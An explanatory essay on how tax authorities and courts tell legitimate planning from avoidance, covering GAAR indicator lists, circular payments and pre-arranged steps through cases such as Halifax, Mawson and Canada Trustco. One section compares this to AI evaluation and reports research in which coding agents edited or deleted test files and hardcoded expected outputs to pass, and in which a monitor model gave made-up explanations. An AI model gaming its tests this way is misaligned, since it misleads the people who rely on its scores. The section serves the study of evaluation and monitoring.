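# When Genuine Planning and Valid AI Solutions Are Mistaken for Avoidance

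## The outward signs of avoidance and what counts as a wrong flag

Tax avoidance means lowering a tax bill by steps that meet the wording of the rules but defeat their purpose. It differs from evasion, in which a taxpayer breaks the law by hiding income or inventing expenses, and from ordinary tax planning, in which a taxpayer chooses an option the law offers and accepts its consequences. Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), a law that denies tax benefits gained through avoidance. People who test AI systems face a similar problem, because a system can earn a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure, or by a valid method that nobody had thought of. Reviewers in both fields have to distinguish abuse from legitimate ingenuity, usually without knowing the actor's motives.

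The border between avoidance and planning is the hard one to draw. The South African Revenue Service's *Discussion Paper on Tax Avoidance and Section 103* (2005) treats the categories as points on a spectrum and accepts that precise lines may be impossible. Its most useful marker, which comes from British judges, is that a planner bears the economic consequences that go with the tax result. Deducting a loss is therefore planning if the taxpayer actually lost the money, but probably avoidance if they are no poorer. Two partners who move their firm into a company and elect to defer the tax on the transfer are also planning, because the statute provides for that deferral.

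### Why decision-makers rely on outward signs

Tax authorities learn little by asking taxpayers for their reasons. Taxpayers know which answer will help them and have a financial interest in giving it, and almost any business deal has some commercial rationale that a competent adviser can write down in advance. Authorities and courts therefore infer a purpose of avoidance from observable features of conduct, called objective indicators.

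The difficulty of seeing motives is only one reason to judge avoidance by its outward signs. In 2005 an Advocate General, who gives the EU's Court of Justice a non-binding opinion before it rules, considered a scheme by the British bank Halifax to recover value added tax (VAT) on building work. The United Kingdom wanted the parties' intentions to decide whether their transactions fell within the VAT system. The Advocate General gave several reasons against this in the opinion, which is available on the legal database Lexploria. In one step of the scheme, Halifax paid about £164,000, including some £25,000 of VAT. If an avoidance motive took a transaction outside the tax, that payment would fall outside it too, and taxpayers could plead their own bad motives whenever it suited them. Suppliers who knew nothing of the scheme might also suffer because of someone else's intentions.

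The Advocate General then imagined a person, A, who follows B's advice without thinking and carries out a transaction whose only explanation is a tax saving. On this view, A loses the tax advantage despite intending no abuse, because the test is whether the activity has another explanation.

### What the official lists contain

India, South Africa and the European Commission each have a list for identifying arrangements without commercial substance. An arrangement has commercial substance if it makes a real change in risk, cash flow, rights or activity apart from the tax result. India's list was in section 97 of its old income tax law and is now in section 180 of the new one, which Indian Kanoon's *Section 180 in The Income Tax Act, 2025* (2025) reproduces. South Africa's is section 80C of its *Income Tax Act, 1962 (Act No. 58 of 1962)* (1962). The European Commission's is in its *Commission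 Recommendation of 6 December 2012 on aggressive tax planning* (2012), a non-binding text that urged EU member states to adopt a common general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR).

| Sign | India, section 180 | South Africa, section 80C | European Commission, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole differs in substance from the legal form of its steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Money or positions go in a circle | "round trip financing" | "round trip financing" | transactions "circular in nature" |
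| Elements offset or cancel each other | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A party is there to make the tax result work | "accommodating party" | "accommodating or tax indifferent party" | Not listed |
| Little effect on business risk or cash flow apart from tax | Yes | The general test, not just a sign | Yes, where the tax benefit is significant |
| A go-between disguises the value, source or ownership of funds | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
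| An asset, transaction or residence has its location mainly for tax | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| The manner of doing business is unusual | In section 179 instead | Not in section 80C | Yes |
| Pre-tax profit is insignificant beside the tax benefit | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

The entries overlap heavily, but the same sign can be conclusive in one country and only suggestive in another. In India an arrangement with any of these features is "deemed" to lack commercial substance, so an officer who establishes round trip financing doesn't have to prove the lack of substance separately. In South Africa the features are merely "indicative", and the Commission only invites national authorities to consider its six. A neighbouring provision in India, set out in Taxsutra's *Section 179* (2025), partly offsets this strictness by also requiring that the arrangement's main purpose be to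 obtain a tax benefit, although in some cases the law presumes that purpose unless the taxpayer proves otherwise.

Some of these signs depend on purpose, which nobody can observe. India's definition of round trip financing covers transfers of funds that have no substantial commercial purpose other than the tax benefit. The Income Tax Department's *Interpretation* (2025), the Indian Act's section of definitions, likewise defines an accommodating party by the main purpose of its participation. Bank records show that money moved, but an officer has to infer that it had no business reason to move. Anyone who reviews a flagged case should check the transfer and the inference about its purpose separately. South Africa's definition of round trip financing, in section 80D of the *Income Tax Act, 1962 (Act No. 58 of 1962)*, is somewhat easier to check because the transfer must also significantly reduce,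 offset or eliminate a party's business risk.

India also changed its list in response to fears of wrong flags. The 2012 version treated three facts as irrelevant to commercial substance: how long an arrangement had lasted, whether anyone had paid tax under it, and whether it included an exit route. Taxpayers objected that these facts often show whether a deal is honest. The Expert Committee's *Report on General Anti Avoidance Rules (GAAR) in Income-tax Act, 1961* (2012) proposed treating them as relevant but not sufficient, and section 180 now does so. The report also proposed limiting the GAAR to arrangements whose main purpose was a tax benefit, and section 179 now does this. The 2012 law had also covered arrangements for which a tax benefit was only one of several main purposes.

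Courts also look at companies with no staff or premises and at pre-arranged steps, which are transactions planned together so that once the first is taken, the rest are expected or bound to follow. The South African Revenue Service lists further signs: needless complexity, high transaction costs, contingent adviser fees, and a mismatch between the tax return and the financial accounts. It also warns that there is no mechanical definition of an abusive scheme.

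### The two parts of abuse

To use a list of signs of avoidance, we need a theory of what the signs are evidence of. In EU law that theory goes back to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2000). In the spring of 1987 the German company Emsland-Stärke sold starch products to two buyers in Switzerland and received export refunds, a subsidy on farm goods that leave the Community. The two buyers had the same address in Lucerne and the same management. As soon as Swiss customs had released the goods, they were taken back into the Community, unaltered and by the same means of transport, some to Germany and some to Italy. The exports met every formal condition for the refund, but German customs demanded about 320,000 marks back.

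The Court of Justice held that a finding of abuse requires two things. First, the objective circumstances must show that the purpose of the rules was not achieved, even though the actor met their formal conditions. Second, the actor must have intended to obtain the advantage by creating those conditions artificially. Collusion between the exporter and importer would be evidence of that intention. The German court that referred the case already thought the refund had failed to achieve its purpose, but the Court of Justice did not declare an abuse on that ground. It left the German court to decide whether the intention existed, which mattered because Emsland-Stärke maintained that it did not know what its buyers planned to do with the starch.

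The Advocate General in *Halifax* read "intention" objectively, so that the test would not depend on hidden motive. On that reading, a court infers the intention from the artificial character of the situation, and finds it only where the activity has no other economic explanation. When the Court of Justice decided *Halifax* in 2006, it also relied on "objective factors", but it required them to show only that a tax advantage was the transactions' essential aim. The European Commission went further in its 2012 text, which treats a purpose as avoidance when the arrangement defeats the object of the tax rules, "regardless of any subjective intentions of the taxpayer". The text treats that purpose as essential when any other purpose looks negligible at most.

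These formulas lead to different results for a deal done half for business and half for tax. The Advocate General would not have treated such a deal as abuse unless national legislation provided otherwise. An EU directive on dividends between parent companies and subsidiaries is stricter, because the tax advantage need only be one of the main purposes. But even under that directive, an arrangement is not abuse merely because it is non-genuine, meaning that it lacks valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 3 April 2025* (2025) confirmed this in the case of the games company Nordcurrent.

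### Three kinds of wrong flag

A false positive is a case flagged as abuse that, on full examination, does not defeat the purpose of the rule. The actor's intentions do not matter. A's case is not a false positive if the transaction defeated that purpose, even though A innocently followed B's advice. If a company chose its structure purely to save tax, its case may well be a false positive. Wrong flags arise in three ways.

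**The sign has an innocent cause.** The observation is correct, but it is wrong to infer avoidance from it. Halifax ran its building work through development companies. The Advocate General saw nothing abnormal in this, even though the bank could have hired builders directly, since there is in principle "no single normal way to conduct an economic activity". The scheme may have been abusive for other reasons, but the extra companies were not evidence of that. Evidence about who else in the trade works this way, and what the feature is for, clears a case of this kind.

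**The actor wanted the advantage, and the rule allows it.** In these cases the reviewer is right about the actor's purpose, but that purpose does not prove avoidance. The Expert Committee's list of such choices for India includes choosing between a dividend and a share buyback, between debt and equity, and between leasing and buying an asset, as well as opening a factory in a special economic zone. It also includes timing, such as selling a property at a loss in a year with profits to set against it. The European Commission (2007) had likewise accepted that tax considerations may play a legitimate role in choosing where to set up a subsidiary. A reviewer settles these cases by reading the rule, not by gathering more facts about the taxpayer's state of mind.

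American lawyers trace the same idea to Judge Learned Hand. *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023) quotes his dictum that anyone may arrange their affairs to keep taxes low, and that it does not matter if a scheme is elaborate as long as the statute was meant to cover what was done. The taxpayer in that case lost because the court decided that the statute was not meant to cover the scheme. American law has since become stricter. Where the economic substance doctrine is relevant, the taxpayer must also show a substantial purpose apart from tax.

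**Someone misread or mismeasured the sign.** The feature was absent or less extensive than alleged. A tax authority may count an exemption in one country but overlook the higher tax the group paid in another, or treat two unrelated deals as a single plan. The remedy is to recheck the facts before arguing about purpose.

### Who decides that a flag was wrong

In tax, several people usually rule in turn on whether a transaction was avoidance, and they disagree. Anand (2025), in *Important Takeaways From The Judgment Of The Telangana High Court On GAAR*, describes an Indian example. An investor, Anvida Bandi, made a long-term gain of about 441 million rupees on shares in one company. She put the proceeds into shares of HCL Technologies and sold those within the same year at a loss of about 176 million rupees. Tax officials concluded that she had incurred the loss only to set it against the gain,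 and the Approving Panel, which must clear any use of the Indian GAAR, ruled against her. The High Court disagreed. It found no direct link between the two sets of trades, held that their timing alone could not justify a GAAR case, and faulted the authorities for asserting intent without concrete evidence.

The court reasoned that the officials had misread the facts and treated independent decisions as one arrangement. Even if everything the officials alleged were true, the flag could still be wrong, because the Expert Committee's list of permitted choices includes the timing of a loss. An official might answer that buying shares in order to produce a loss is different from choosing when to sell a property that has already fallen in value. The judgment doesn't fully settle the argument either, because, as Anand points out, the court relied on the committee's advice to keep stock exchange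 trades outside the GAAR, and the government never put that exemption into its rules.

Disputes of this sort persist because several of the questions have no observable answer. Someone must judge what the rule was for, how large a part tax may play in a decision, and what the actor would have done without the advantage. The Advocate General cautioned that the "normal" transaction a court compares with the real one may be imaginary. A court may also reject a flag because the burden of proof was not met, without finding that the arrangement respected the rule, so the number of cases authorities lose is only a rough guide to the number of wrong flags.

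### The same problem in AI evaluation

When developers test an AI system, they judge its work by a specification, which is the written task, rules and scoring. The grader is whatever produces the score, whether a set of tests, a rubric, or another model acting as judge. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats what the designers of the scoring method wanted. This matches both parts of the legal idea, because the system meets the formal condition (the tests pass) without the result the tests were there to secure, and it produces the pass artificially.

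Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, built a set of 154 hard programming problems to study this. Each AI agent worked in a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, some of the test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit all of these. The researchers looked for four signs:

- changes to the test files, or their deletion;
- special-cased answers, where the code contains or looks up the expected outputs in place of a general method;
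- a solution that passes the visible tests and fails others that the researchers had held back;
- an adverse verdict from a language model acting as judge.

A human reviewer made the final decision on flagged cases. Evaluators also distrust scores far above what a system achieves elsewhere. But Kezendirane (2026) points out in *Hacking or Just Failing?* that an agent's visible score can exceed its real progress either because the agent gamed the score or because it made mistakes. In the second case, the agent did not circumvent anything, since it attempted what the specification required and fell short.

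Wrong flags arise here in the same ways as in tax. In six of the *EvilGenie* runs, Google's Gemini deleted the test script, which looks like tampering, but its solution was correct every time. Gabor and colleagues attribute the deletions to training that taught the model to clean up after itself. Other honest solutions failed a single held-back test because they were slow or missed an edge case. An agent may also pursue the score and reach it by a permitted route, as happened in an airline booking test whose grader did not allow for the solution. One judge model misread a legitimate program as a mere rule of thumb because the code contained an adjustable parameter. A monitor can also flag the right runs without reading the signs correctly. In Kezendirane's experiments, a small monitoring model given the full record flagged all 25 runs with a certain exploit and none of 25 honest look-alikes,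 but its explanations described actions that had never occurred. When given additional structured evidence, it flagged 15 of the look-alikes too.

Sometimes the tests are at fault. For nine of the 154 problems, they accepted only one of several valid answers or included cases that violated the specification. The three commercial coding agents in the study hardcoded answers in four, three and two of those nine problems, compared with at most about 2% of the others. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the pattern makes sense because an agent can hardly pass without copying the expected answer when that answer is arbitrary. Gabor and colleagues concede that it is unclear what counts as reward hacking for many of these problems.

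The comparison with tax is limited because an AI evaluator can often find out what was intended more directly than a judge can. A judge has to reconstruct a legislature's purpose from texts, such as the statute and, in EU law, the recitals that set out its reasons. The many people who voted for the statute may have had no common view of the case at hand. A task's designer is often one person or a small team, so the evaluator can ask whether the unexpected route was acceptable. That is not always possible, as with the *EvilGenie* problems, which came from an existing collection. A test that accepts one arbitrary answer may also not reflect any intention, and a designer asked after seeing the result may be deciding the point for the first time.

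## Judging payments that go in a circle

A circular arrangement is a set of payments or steps that returns money or positions to where they began. It appears on all three official lists of signs. Money also returns to its starting point in much ordinary finance, often because a lender wants security. Suspicion is still natural, since a bank that lends £10 million in the morning and has it back by evening does not seem to have financed anything. A reviewer judging a flagged arrangement therefore has to find out what changed while the money went round.

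### Why ordinary finance produces circles

The simplest case is a security deposit. Suppose a bank lends a company £5 million on condition that the company keeps £1 million in a blocked account at the same bank. A fifth of the loan returns to the lender at once. The bank wants the deposit because it can take the cash if the company defaults. It may also want it because cash security reduces the capital that regulators require it to hold against the risk in the loan.

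In a sale and leaseback, a company sells an asset and rents it back from the buyer, so it raises a lump sum without losing the use of the asset. Over the years, the seller pays the price back to the buyer as rent. The buyer often borrows the price and repays the loan from that rent. If the buyer also wants a deposit as security, and the seller places it with the bank that made the loan, much of the price returns to that bank on the first day. This can happen without anyone designing it for tax purposes, and it is likely wherever the same few banks lend to buyers and hold sellers' money.

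Payments within a group of companies can go in a circle because the group manages its cash centrally. A subsidiary might pay its parent a dividend of £3 million and borrow the same £3 million back that afternoon. Both bank balances end the day unchanged, but the parent now has a lender's claim on the subsidiary. If the subsidiary fails, the parent can claim its £3 million alongside other lenders, ahead of shareholders. The subsidiary also has to pay interest, which, unlike dividends, companies can usually deduct from taxable profit. The loop therefore has a legal effect and a tax effect, and the bank statements don't show which one the group wanted.

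### A sale and leaseback in numbers

In an invented example, a dairy owns a bottling plant worth £10 million. A leasing company borrows £10 million from its parent bank, buys the plant and rents it back to the dairy for five years. The dairy has no immediate use for the money, so it deposits the full price with the bank as security for the rent. If the bank fails, the dairy may set its lost deposit against the rent it still owes. The table shows money received as plus and money paid as minus, in millions of pounds, and ignores interest for simplicity.

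| Payment | Bank | Leasing company | Dairy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one: bank lends the price to the leasing company | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Day one: leasing company buys the plant | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Day one: dairy deposits the price with the bank | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Net on day one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Years 1 to 5: bank repays the deposit, 2 a year | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| Years 1 to 5: dairy pays rent, 1.8 a year | 0 | +9 | −9 |
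| Years 1 to 5: leasing company repays the loan, 1.8 a year | +9 | −9 | 0 |
| End of year 5: leasing company repays the rest of the loan | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Net over five years | 0 | −1 | +1 |

On day one the payments cancel. Over the five years they nearly cancel, leaving the leasing company £1 million down and the dairy £1 million up. That £1 million is the real price of whatever the plant is worth after year five.

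The change of ownership therefore matters, because the leasing company makes £0.5 million if it sells the old plant for £1.5 million and loses £0.6 million if it gets only £0.4 million. Cash flow has changed too, because the dairy has an extra £0.2 million a year. Credit risk has changed the least. The deposit covers the rent, so the leasing company hardly depends on the dairy's solvency, but the bank can recover its last £1 million only if the plant sells for enough. All these changes are small compared with the £10 million that went in a circle.

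The tax result depends on who owns the plant. Suppose the law lets an owner deduct the full price in the first year, and the tax rate is 25%. The leasing company saves £2.5 million in year one. It then pays tax on £9 million of rent and on whatever it gets for the plant. If it sells the plant for £1 million, it pays back the £2.5 million, so it gains only by paying the tax later. A dairy with no taxable profits could not have used the deduction, and this is a common reason to lease equipment instead of owning it.

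If the dairy must instead buy the plant back for £1 million at the end of year five, every payment in the table stays the same, and the extra one brings each party's net cash to zero. The dairy owns the plant, as it did at the start, and the leasing company cannot gain or lose from the plant's value. The arrangement's only effects are that the leasing company has put off paying £2.5 million of tax and that there is a risk the dairy will spend its £0.2 million a year and be unable to pay the £1 million.

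A reviewer who traces only the first day's payments cannot tell the two versions apart, because the difference is in a clause about year five. The same check applies to circles that don't involve money. When an AI agent temporarily upgrades an airline passenger's cabin, for example, a reviewer would check the booking the passenger ends up with.

A legal ruling can still differ from this economic answer, because tax statutes often make a deduction depend on a narrower fact, such as whether the buyer paid a price and became the owner. The courts decided the largest British dispute about a circular lease on that question.

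### When the circle is beside the point

Bord Gáis Éireann (BGE), the Irish state gas company, built a pipeline under the Irish Sea between 1991 and 1993. On 31 December 1993 it sold the pipeline for about £91 million to Barclays Mercantile, the leasing arm of the British bank Barclays, and leased it back for about 30 years. Barclays Mercantile claimed capital allowances, the British tax deduction for the falling value of business equipment. The House of Lords' *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson (Inspector of Taxes)* (2004) sets out the conditions for claiming them: a trader must have spent capital on equipment wholly and exclusively for its trade, and must own the equipment as a result.

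The money went round like this:

1. Barclays Bank lent Barclays Mercantile the price at a fixed 10.95%.
2. Barclays Mercantile paid it to BGE.
3. BGE deposited slightly more than the price with Deepstream, a Jersey company.
4. Deepstream placed the same amount with a Barclays subsidiary in the Isle of Man, and from there it returned to Barclays Bank.

Most of these details come from *ABC Ltd v Inspector Of Taxes* (2001), the anonymised decision of the Special Commissioners, the first tribunal to hear the case. On each rent day, equal sums were to pass from the Isle of Man to Deepstream, then to BGE, then to BGE's British subsidiary as a fee for transporting gas, and finally to Barclays Mercantile as rent. The deposit backed a guarantee of the rent and let Barclays treat the finance as risk-free when calculating how much capital it had to hold.

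The Special Commissioners concluded that the scheme had no commercial reality. On appeal, Mr Justice Park also ruled against Barclays Mercantile, but for a narrower reason. A finance lease normally gives the customer equipment it could not otherwise afford, or cash for its business. BGE already had the pipeline, still owed the banks that had financed its construction, and could not use the £91 million for anything else. The magazine Taxation (2002) reported that Park thought Barclays Mercantile had, in commercial terms, spent its money on the rights to the later payments, not on a pipeline.

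The Court of Appeal reversed this, and in November 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed. Under the statute, the allowance depended on what the buyer spent, what it bought and whether it became the owner, not on what the seller did with the price. Nobody disputed that Barclays Mercantile owned the pipeline or that it earned taxable rent from it. The Lords called Barclays Bank's presence at both ends of the circle "happenstances" and held that none of the circular steps was needed to earn the allowance.

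One way to apply this reasoning is to change the suspicious step and check whether the claim still holds. If BGE had spent the £91 million on another pipeline, Barclays Mercantile would still have paid the same price, owned the same asset and received the same rent. The UK Supreme Court, which took over the House of Lords' judicial role, returned to the case in *Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Tower MCashback LLP 1* (2011). Lord Walker, who had sat in both cases, wrote that tax officials cannot defeat such a scheme just by showing that money went in a circle. He stressed that Barclays Mercantile had borrowed and bought on fully commercial terms, and that BGE had tied up the money entirely for its own benefit.

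### When little is left outside the circle

On the day they decided *Mawson*, the same five judges ruled against the life insurer Scottish Provident. Just before a change in the tax rules, the insurer and Citibank had sold each other options over the same British government bonds, which were trading near 100. Citibank paid about 30 for the right to buy the bonds from the insurer at 70, and the insurer paid about 10 for the right to buy them from Citibank at 90. The old rules did not tax the insurer's net receipt of 20. When both sides used their options, the insurer lost 20, which the new rules would let it deduct.

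One option could have been used without the other only if the bond price fell below 90, because the insurer would then have had no reason to use its own. According to Taxation (2004), the insurer argued that the small chance of such a fall was a real risk, so each option had to count separately. The Lords found that the parties had chosen the figure of 90 to create the risk, which had no commercial justification, and treated the options as one transaction that produced no real loss. The case summary *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Scottish Provident Institution* quotes Lord Nicholls as saying that courts should consider a scheme "as it was intended to operate".

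A reviewer who finds some residual risk should therefore ask why it is there. The leasing company in the invented example bears a risk on the old plant because anyone who owns equipment does. Scottish Provident's risk served no purpose except to make two matching options look separate.

*Tower MCashback* shows that a circular payment can fail even when the buyer did acquire something. Investors formed partnerships to buy rights in software for a shopping rewards scheme, and claimed allowances on the full price. Of every £300,000 an investor put in, £75,000 was the investor's own money and £225,000 was an interest-free loan that the lender could recover only from the software's earnings. About £50,000 reached the software company and £25,000 went on fees. The borrowed £225,000 went straight into a deposit that secured the loan.

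BGE had no pressing need for cash, but this seller needed money to launch its product and accepted a small fraction of the stated price. The tribunal had also found that the rights were worth far less than the stated price. The UK Supreme Court allowed only a quarter of the allowances, because the borrowed money had not gone towards buying software rights in any meaningful sense. A reviewer can check the documents for the same features: a price well above market value, a loan on terms no ordinary lender would offer, and a seller who never had control of the money.

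Even so, judges have found these cases hard to tell apart. In *Tower MCashback*, the High Court judge and the Court of Appeal had both relied on *Mawson* and thought the full price was genuine expenditure. In *Peterson*, a New Zealand case about investors in a film, the production company had immediately sent borrowed money back to the lender without the investors' knowledge. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, ruled three to two that the investors could depreciate the full inflated cost.

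New Zealand's more recent *Frucor* litigation concerned a loan instead of a purchase. In January 2002 a holding company in the Danone food group bought the drinks maker Frucor for NZ$298 million. According to the press summary of the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Frucor Suntory New Zealand Limited v Commissioner of Inland Revenue* (2022), another group company, Danone Asia, provided NZ$150 million of this in return for shares. In March 2003 the holding company raised NZ$204 million from Deutsche Bank, which it would repay after five years in shares instead of cash. It paid the bank about NZ$66 million in interest over the five years and deducted this from its taxable profit.

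But Danone Asia had first paid Deutsche Bank about NZ$149 million for the shares the bank would later receive. So most of the NZ$204 million came from the group and went back to it, and the bank put in only about NZ$55 million of its own. On that view, about NZ$55 million of the "interest" repaid the bank's money, and about NZ$11 million was a charge for lending it. Borrowers can deduct interest but not repayments of the loan itself.

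Frucor won in the High Court and lost in the Court of Appeal. It then lost in the Supreme Court by four judges to one (DLA Piper, *Frucor and New Zealand's sudden death penalty regime*, 2022). According to *New Zealand: Major Tax Avoidance Win*, the majority found that the purpose and effect of the arrangement was to make payments deductible when they were, in economic substance, repayments of principal. The Supreme Court also restored penalties for taking an abusive tax position, which the Court of Appeal had refused to impose (Inland Revenue, *Supreme Court confirms Frucor's tax avoidance and finds shortfall penalties apply*). The tax was NZ$7.4 million and the penalties were NZ$3.7 million, according to Carroll's *Frucor loses appeal in $13m battle with Inland Revenue*.

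The circle mattered here because it enlarged the deduction. Without the NZ$149 million loop, the borrower would have had an ordinary loan of about NZ$55 million, paid off over five years, with much less deductible interest. Barclays Mercantile, by contrast, would still have paid £91 million for a pipeline if BGE had made no deposit.

### Canada Trustco and the change in Canadian law

Britain had no GAAR when the Lords decided *Mawson*, so the Lords had only the allowance provision to interpret. Canada had one when its Supreme Court considered a similar lease a year later. In 2003, the trial judge at the Tax Court of Canada had asked whether that lease was legitimate financing or "a contrived purchase of a tax benefit wrapped up in commercial trappings".

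The lender Canada Trustco wanted deductions to set against its large taxable income from leases. On 17 December 1996 it bought trailers from Transamerica Leasing for C$120 million, their fair market value. It borrowed C$97.4 million from the Royal Bank of Canada and put in C$24.9 million of its own, which also covered fees. It leased the trailers to an English company, Maple Assets, which sublet them to Transamerica, so they never left Transamerica's possession.

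Transamerica then paid all its rent in advance, keeping a benefit worth 3.35% of the price, or about C$4 million. Maple Assets deposited an amount equal to the loan with the Royal Bank and used the rest to fund the purchase of an Ontario government bond. The bond cost about C$19 million, would pay C$33.5 million in December 2005, and served as Canada Trustco's security. For 1997, Canada Trustco claimed a depreciation deduction of C$31,196,700 against lease income of C$51,787,114.

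The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005) explains why the government lost. Both sides accepted that there was a tax benefit and that Canada Trustco had entered the deal mainly to get it. They disagreed only about whether the deal was abusive, meaning that it defeated the purpose of the depreciation rules. The government argued that Canada Trustco's true cost was nothing, because the loan had in effect gone back to the bank on the day it was made and Canada Trustco ran no real risk.

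The court replied that "cost" in these rules meant the amount paid for the asset. Parliament had written a different measure into the Act where it wanted one, as when a buyer receives government assistance. If cost meant money at risk, the deduction would vary with the degree of risk in every deal and taxpayers could not plan. The court added that a finance company can be expected to reduce its risks. It also accepted the trial judge's finding that the deal was close enough to an ordinary sale and leaseback, a type of deal the government agreed was legitimate.

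Parliament has since given courts more reason to consider circular payments, through amendments passed in 2024 that cover transactions from 1 January of that year. Under these amendments, a significant lack of economic substance is an important consideration that tends to indicate abuse. One indicator of this lack is that the taxpayer's chances of profit and loss stay substantially the same, which can be the result of a circular flow of funds. Another is that the expected tax benefit exceeds the expected non-tax return. The amendments also extended the GAAR to transactions for which a tax benefit was one of the main purposes, rather than the primary purpose as before.

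That last change would make no difference to *Canada Trustco*, because the government had already won the point about purpose, but the rule on economic substance might change the result. Canada Trustco put in C$24.9 million and stood to receive C$33.5 million about nine years later, a return of roughly 3.4% a year before tax. The Ontario bond at the centre of the deal yielded about 6.5% on the same figures. A lender that accepts about half the return available on its own security is probably getting the rest of its reward from the tax deduction. A court could well find that such a deal significantly lacked economic substance.

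The taxpayer could still win, because under the new rule a lack of economic substance counts against the taxpayer but doesn't decide the case. The court must still determine what the depreciation rules are for. In 2005 the judges thought the answer was clear, and a later court that read "cost" in the same way could reach the same result. TaxPage (2026) reports a Canadian tax lawyer's view that *Canada Trustco*'s instruction to look at the purpose of the provision has shaped every GAAR case since. The government's chances would be better now, mainly because it could cite a statute when it relied on the circular payments.

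### Whether the courts missed real abuse

Critics can say that *Mawson* and *Canada Trustco* were abuses that the courts failed to stop, in which case the tax officials who flagged them were right. The documents in *Mawson* give this objection some force because they suggest that the circular payments were planned. In April 1992 Barclays offered BGE funding well below the commercial rate and "an effective up-front substantial discount" on the cost of the project. Deepstream was to pay BGE a separate sum on each rent day from 1995 to 2002, which an internal summary called a "subsidy". The Special Commissioners also found that Barclays Mercantile knew before it signed that cash equal to the price would back the rent.

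On this view, BGE gained nothing from the lease except a share of a British tax saving, and British taxpayers paid for it. The sums may have been large, since Mondaq's *Defeased Leases* says the ruling settled the tax treatment of many existing leases of this type, in which a deposit covers the rent. The objection is at least as strong against *Canada Trustco*, because the return before tax was so poor. The court in that case also gave the taxpayer the benefit of any doubt, so its decision shows only that the government had not proved abuse.

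The reply is that leasing was supposed to share the tax saving. A leasing company that claims depreciation can charge a lower rent, and governments knew this when they gave the deduction to the owner. Canada's special rules limited deductions on leased property but exempted some types, including the trailers. The trial judge quoted a statement that leases of exempt property would remain "acceptable means of providing lower cost financing". The leasing company also pays tax on the rent, so much of the benefit comes from delaying tax, as in the dairy example.

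A different ruling in *Mawson* would also have had the odd result that Barclays Mercantile lost its allowances because BGE saved the price, but would have kept them if BGE had spent it. The Advocate General in *Halifax* raised a similar concern about suppliers who suffer because of someone else's intentions, although Barclays Mercantile can hardly claim it was an innocent outsider. The clearer remedy is to change the rule. The British judgment *Altrad Services Limited & Anor. v The Commissioners for HMRC* explains that accountants had long treated finance leases as loans in substance, yet until 2006 the allowances generally went to the owner. Parliament then moved them to the customer for many longer leases.

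The reply is persuasive for *Mawson* if the allowance was meant to compensate whoever owned the equipment and bore its loss of value. If it was meant to encourage new equipment, the case is closer, though Barclays did make its offer while BGE was still building the pipeline, and promised to make the pipeline cheaper. *Canada Trustco* is a weaker example of a false positive. The court cleared the deal under the law of the time, but the taxpayer's low return suggests that the officials were right about what the taxpayer was paying for.

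## Judging steps that were planned in advance

Money can return to where it started within one day, as it did in the leases, only if someone has arranged every payment beforehand. Reviewers also treat such planning as a sign of avoidance when no money comes back. Planning alone is weak evidence of avoidance, because people who move large sums usually plan the next step.

### Why honest deals need planning

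Suppose a company owes a bank £8 million, secured on its factory, and wants to switch to a cheaper lender. The new bank won't lend until it has the factory as security, and the old bank won't release the factory until it has been repaid. The lawyers solve this by collecting all the signatures beforehand and completing every step at the same moment. A merger similarly needs approval from shareholders, lenders and regulators, and if any of them refuses, the companies usually call it off.

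Investors often plan year-end sales to reduce their tax. An investor who made a gain in May might search her portfolio in the last week of the tax year for a share that has fallen, and sell it so that the loss reduces the tax on the gain. She planned the sale for tax reasons, but she did lose money on the share.

A reviewer can learn from the planning which steps to look at together, but not whether the whole arrangement is abusive. Official approval of a plan doesn't settle that question either. Mondaq's *GAAR panel terms Hinduja Group demerger an impermissible avoidance arrangement* describes how one company in India's Hinduja Group took over another's digital and media business. A company-law tribunal approved the scheme in November 2022, and the tax department did not challenge it at the time. In October 2025 the Approving Panel for India's GAAR declared it impermissible.

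### The American tests

American courts can treat formally separate steps as one transaction under what lawyers call the step transaction doctrine. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the US Tax Court's picture of a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only for the sake of the tax result. A court may ignore or rearrange the stops. Golding & Golding's *Step Transaction Doctrine Explained* lists three alternative tests for deciding when to do so:

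- Binding commitment: when the taxpayer took the first step, there was already a legal obligation to take the later ones.
- Mutual interdependence: the steps depend on each other so closely that the early ones would have been "fruitless" without the rest.
- End result: the steps are prearranged parts of a single transaction, and the parties intended from the outset to reach its final result.

A binding commitment is the easiest of these to check, since a reviewer only has to read the contracts. It is also the easiest to avoid, because parties who trust each other can wait to sign the last contract until the first step is complete. The Tax Adviser notes that courts have seldom applied the binding commitment test.

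Interdependence is harder to disguise. According to Tax Notes, a court judges the relationship between the steps from a reasonable reading of the objective facts. Steps that were planned together are not always interdependent. In *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, landowners gave a conservation charity options to buy three parcels of land below market value, and claimed tax deductions for the part that was a gift. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, argued that the three sales were interdependent. Judge Chiechi ruled for the landowners because the charity had no duty to buy all three parcels and could have used any of the options alone, depending on how much money Congress provided.

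The end result test depends on an intention to reach a certain result, which need not have anything to do with tax. A court must also consider the whole series of steps from its beginning. The Federal Circuit's *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023) concerned an investment fund whose agreements with the Bank of Nova Scotia dated from 2006 and 2007. In 2011 the bank bought a note from the fund at a loss, and the fund paid the bank $24 million to compensate. The IRS treated the sale and the payment as one transaction and refused a deduction for the fund's loss. A lower court agreed, but according to Parsons Behle & Latimer's *Federal Court Clarifies Step Transaction Doctrine in GSS Holdings*, it had looked only at the $24 million payment.

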